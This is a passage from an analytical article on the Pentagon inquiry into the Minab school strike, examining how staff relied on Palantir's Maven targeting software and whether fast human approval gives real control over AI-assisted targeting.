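Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports Palantir's reply that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Former military officials had earlier told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame.

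These statements are compatible, because software can work as its contract requires while its users depend on a check that it does not perform. If that happened here, the staff made the same mistake as an operator who assumes that a valley without cues is empty. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly stresses that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. AI still played a part, since the software helped shorten the time in which someone might have noticed the error.

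CNN's account fits less easily with Bloomberg's. In one, staff ignored warnings about old intelligence, and in the other they relied on software to give such warnings. Different people may have used different programs, or the alerts may have been so common that staff stopped reading them. If most targets on the list had alerts, an alert on this building would have done little to distinguish it. Investigators could check how common alerts were by counting those on the other first-day targets, but no such count is public.

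There is also little official information on the rest of the case. In March, NPR quoted an official as saying that a preliminary US assessment had put the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). The formal investigation went to Central Command for review in April. President Trump said in June that it might never be possible to determine fault, and in early July there was still no final accounting (Associated Press, 2026). The findings were still unpublished when Bloomberg reported on them in September.

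That month a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike. The White House dismissed the body behind the report. The finding is not binding, and it concerns whether the attack was lawful, so it does not settle what part the software played.

### Could software have caught the mistake?

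Developers and some targeting experts instead conclude from Minab that the military needs more automation. The Los Angeles Times describes a proposal to check each target against public sources such as Google Maps and send any contradiction to a person. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. These functions have already found some anomalies, according to an unnamed person cited by Bloomberg, but the number of anomalies and the false-alarm rate are not public.

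The idea is sound in principle, because checking a list is easier than searching a landscape. Suppose that five of 1,000 proposed targets are really civilian sites, and that the check flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. It would flag four civilian sites and about 50 valid targets. Reviewing all 54 at half an hour each would take 27 hours of work, which four people could finish in a day. Only about one flag in 13 would be correct, but each correct flag could save many lives.

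The fifth civilian site would still be on the list, now recorded as having passed an automatic check. If staff then looked less carefully at unflagged targets, some of the check's benefit could be lost. The check would also be useless if staff ignored its flags to save time, as they reportedly ignored the alerts before the strike.

### Does speed make human approval empty?

US officials maintain that people still decide. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "AI is not making lethal decisions." Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, argues that Maven replaces eight or nine separate systems and that people used to move detections between them by hand. This is an advantage, since copying coordinates between programs takes time and introduces errors. Cueing can also find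 things that people miss, as it apparently did at Barisha.

Critics accept that a person clicks the button, but question how much control that gives. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing in Congress, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), took evidence from five witnesses from human rights organisations, research institutes and a university. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that some of them warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure real control when software works faster than people can verify its output. The witnesses included no Pentagon official, serving operator or Palantir representative, so the hearing did not test the critics' case against the views of those who use the system.

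Manson's 2024 article contains the best-known description of such approval. A targeter with the XVIII Airborne Corps told her that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven (45 seconds each), compared with 30 without it (two minutes each). He described agreeing with the software as "Accept. Accept. Accept." His account shows how fast approval can become, but it includes no error rate. He may have been confirming tanks he could recognise at a glance or approving whatever appeared on the screen, and his clicks would have looked the same to an observer either way.

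The pace in Iran was similar. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Each target could have had more than 86 seconds of attention, because many people worked on the list and could start before the war. Half an hour of independent checking for each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. Politico reported that Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-casualty team from ten people to one. Ten people would need more than six shifts to do that much checking, and one person would need about 63.

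The speed of the software therefore explains only part of the problem. A commander can use the hours it saves to check each target more thoroughly or to attack more of them. Commanders may have to decide quickly about a missile launcher because it will soon drive away, but buildings don't move, and planners could have checked the one in Minab weeks before the war. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a witness at the hearing, told O'Connor that forces currently use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. Former officials say in the same article that the systems largely worked as their designers intended, which is hard to reconcile with its headline about betrayal by AI.

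The law largely leaves this choice to commanders. Lyngaas explains that it holds them responsible for attacks but sets no explicit limit on where in the targeting process they may use AI. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that the present form of human oversight can't continue at machine speed, and that allied governments should agree which judgements remain human before they fully integrate such systems. Such an agreement would help only if the people making those judgements also have time and independent evidence.

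The Pentagon could test the two positions by inserting targets with known errors, such as an outdated record or a civilian site, into exercises run at wartime pace and counting how many the staff reject. Catching nearly all of them would support Hegseth's assurance, while catching few would support the critics' view of what approval means in practice. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials in September about possibly faulty AI-assisted operations. By then the military had struck thousands of targets in Iran but had not published how many proposed targets its staff had rejected, or why.
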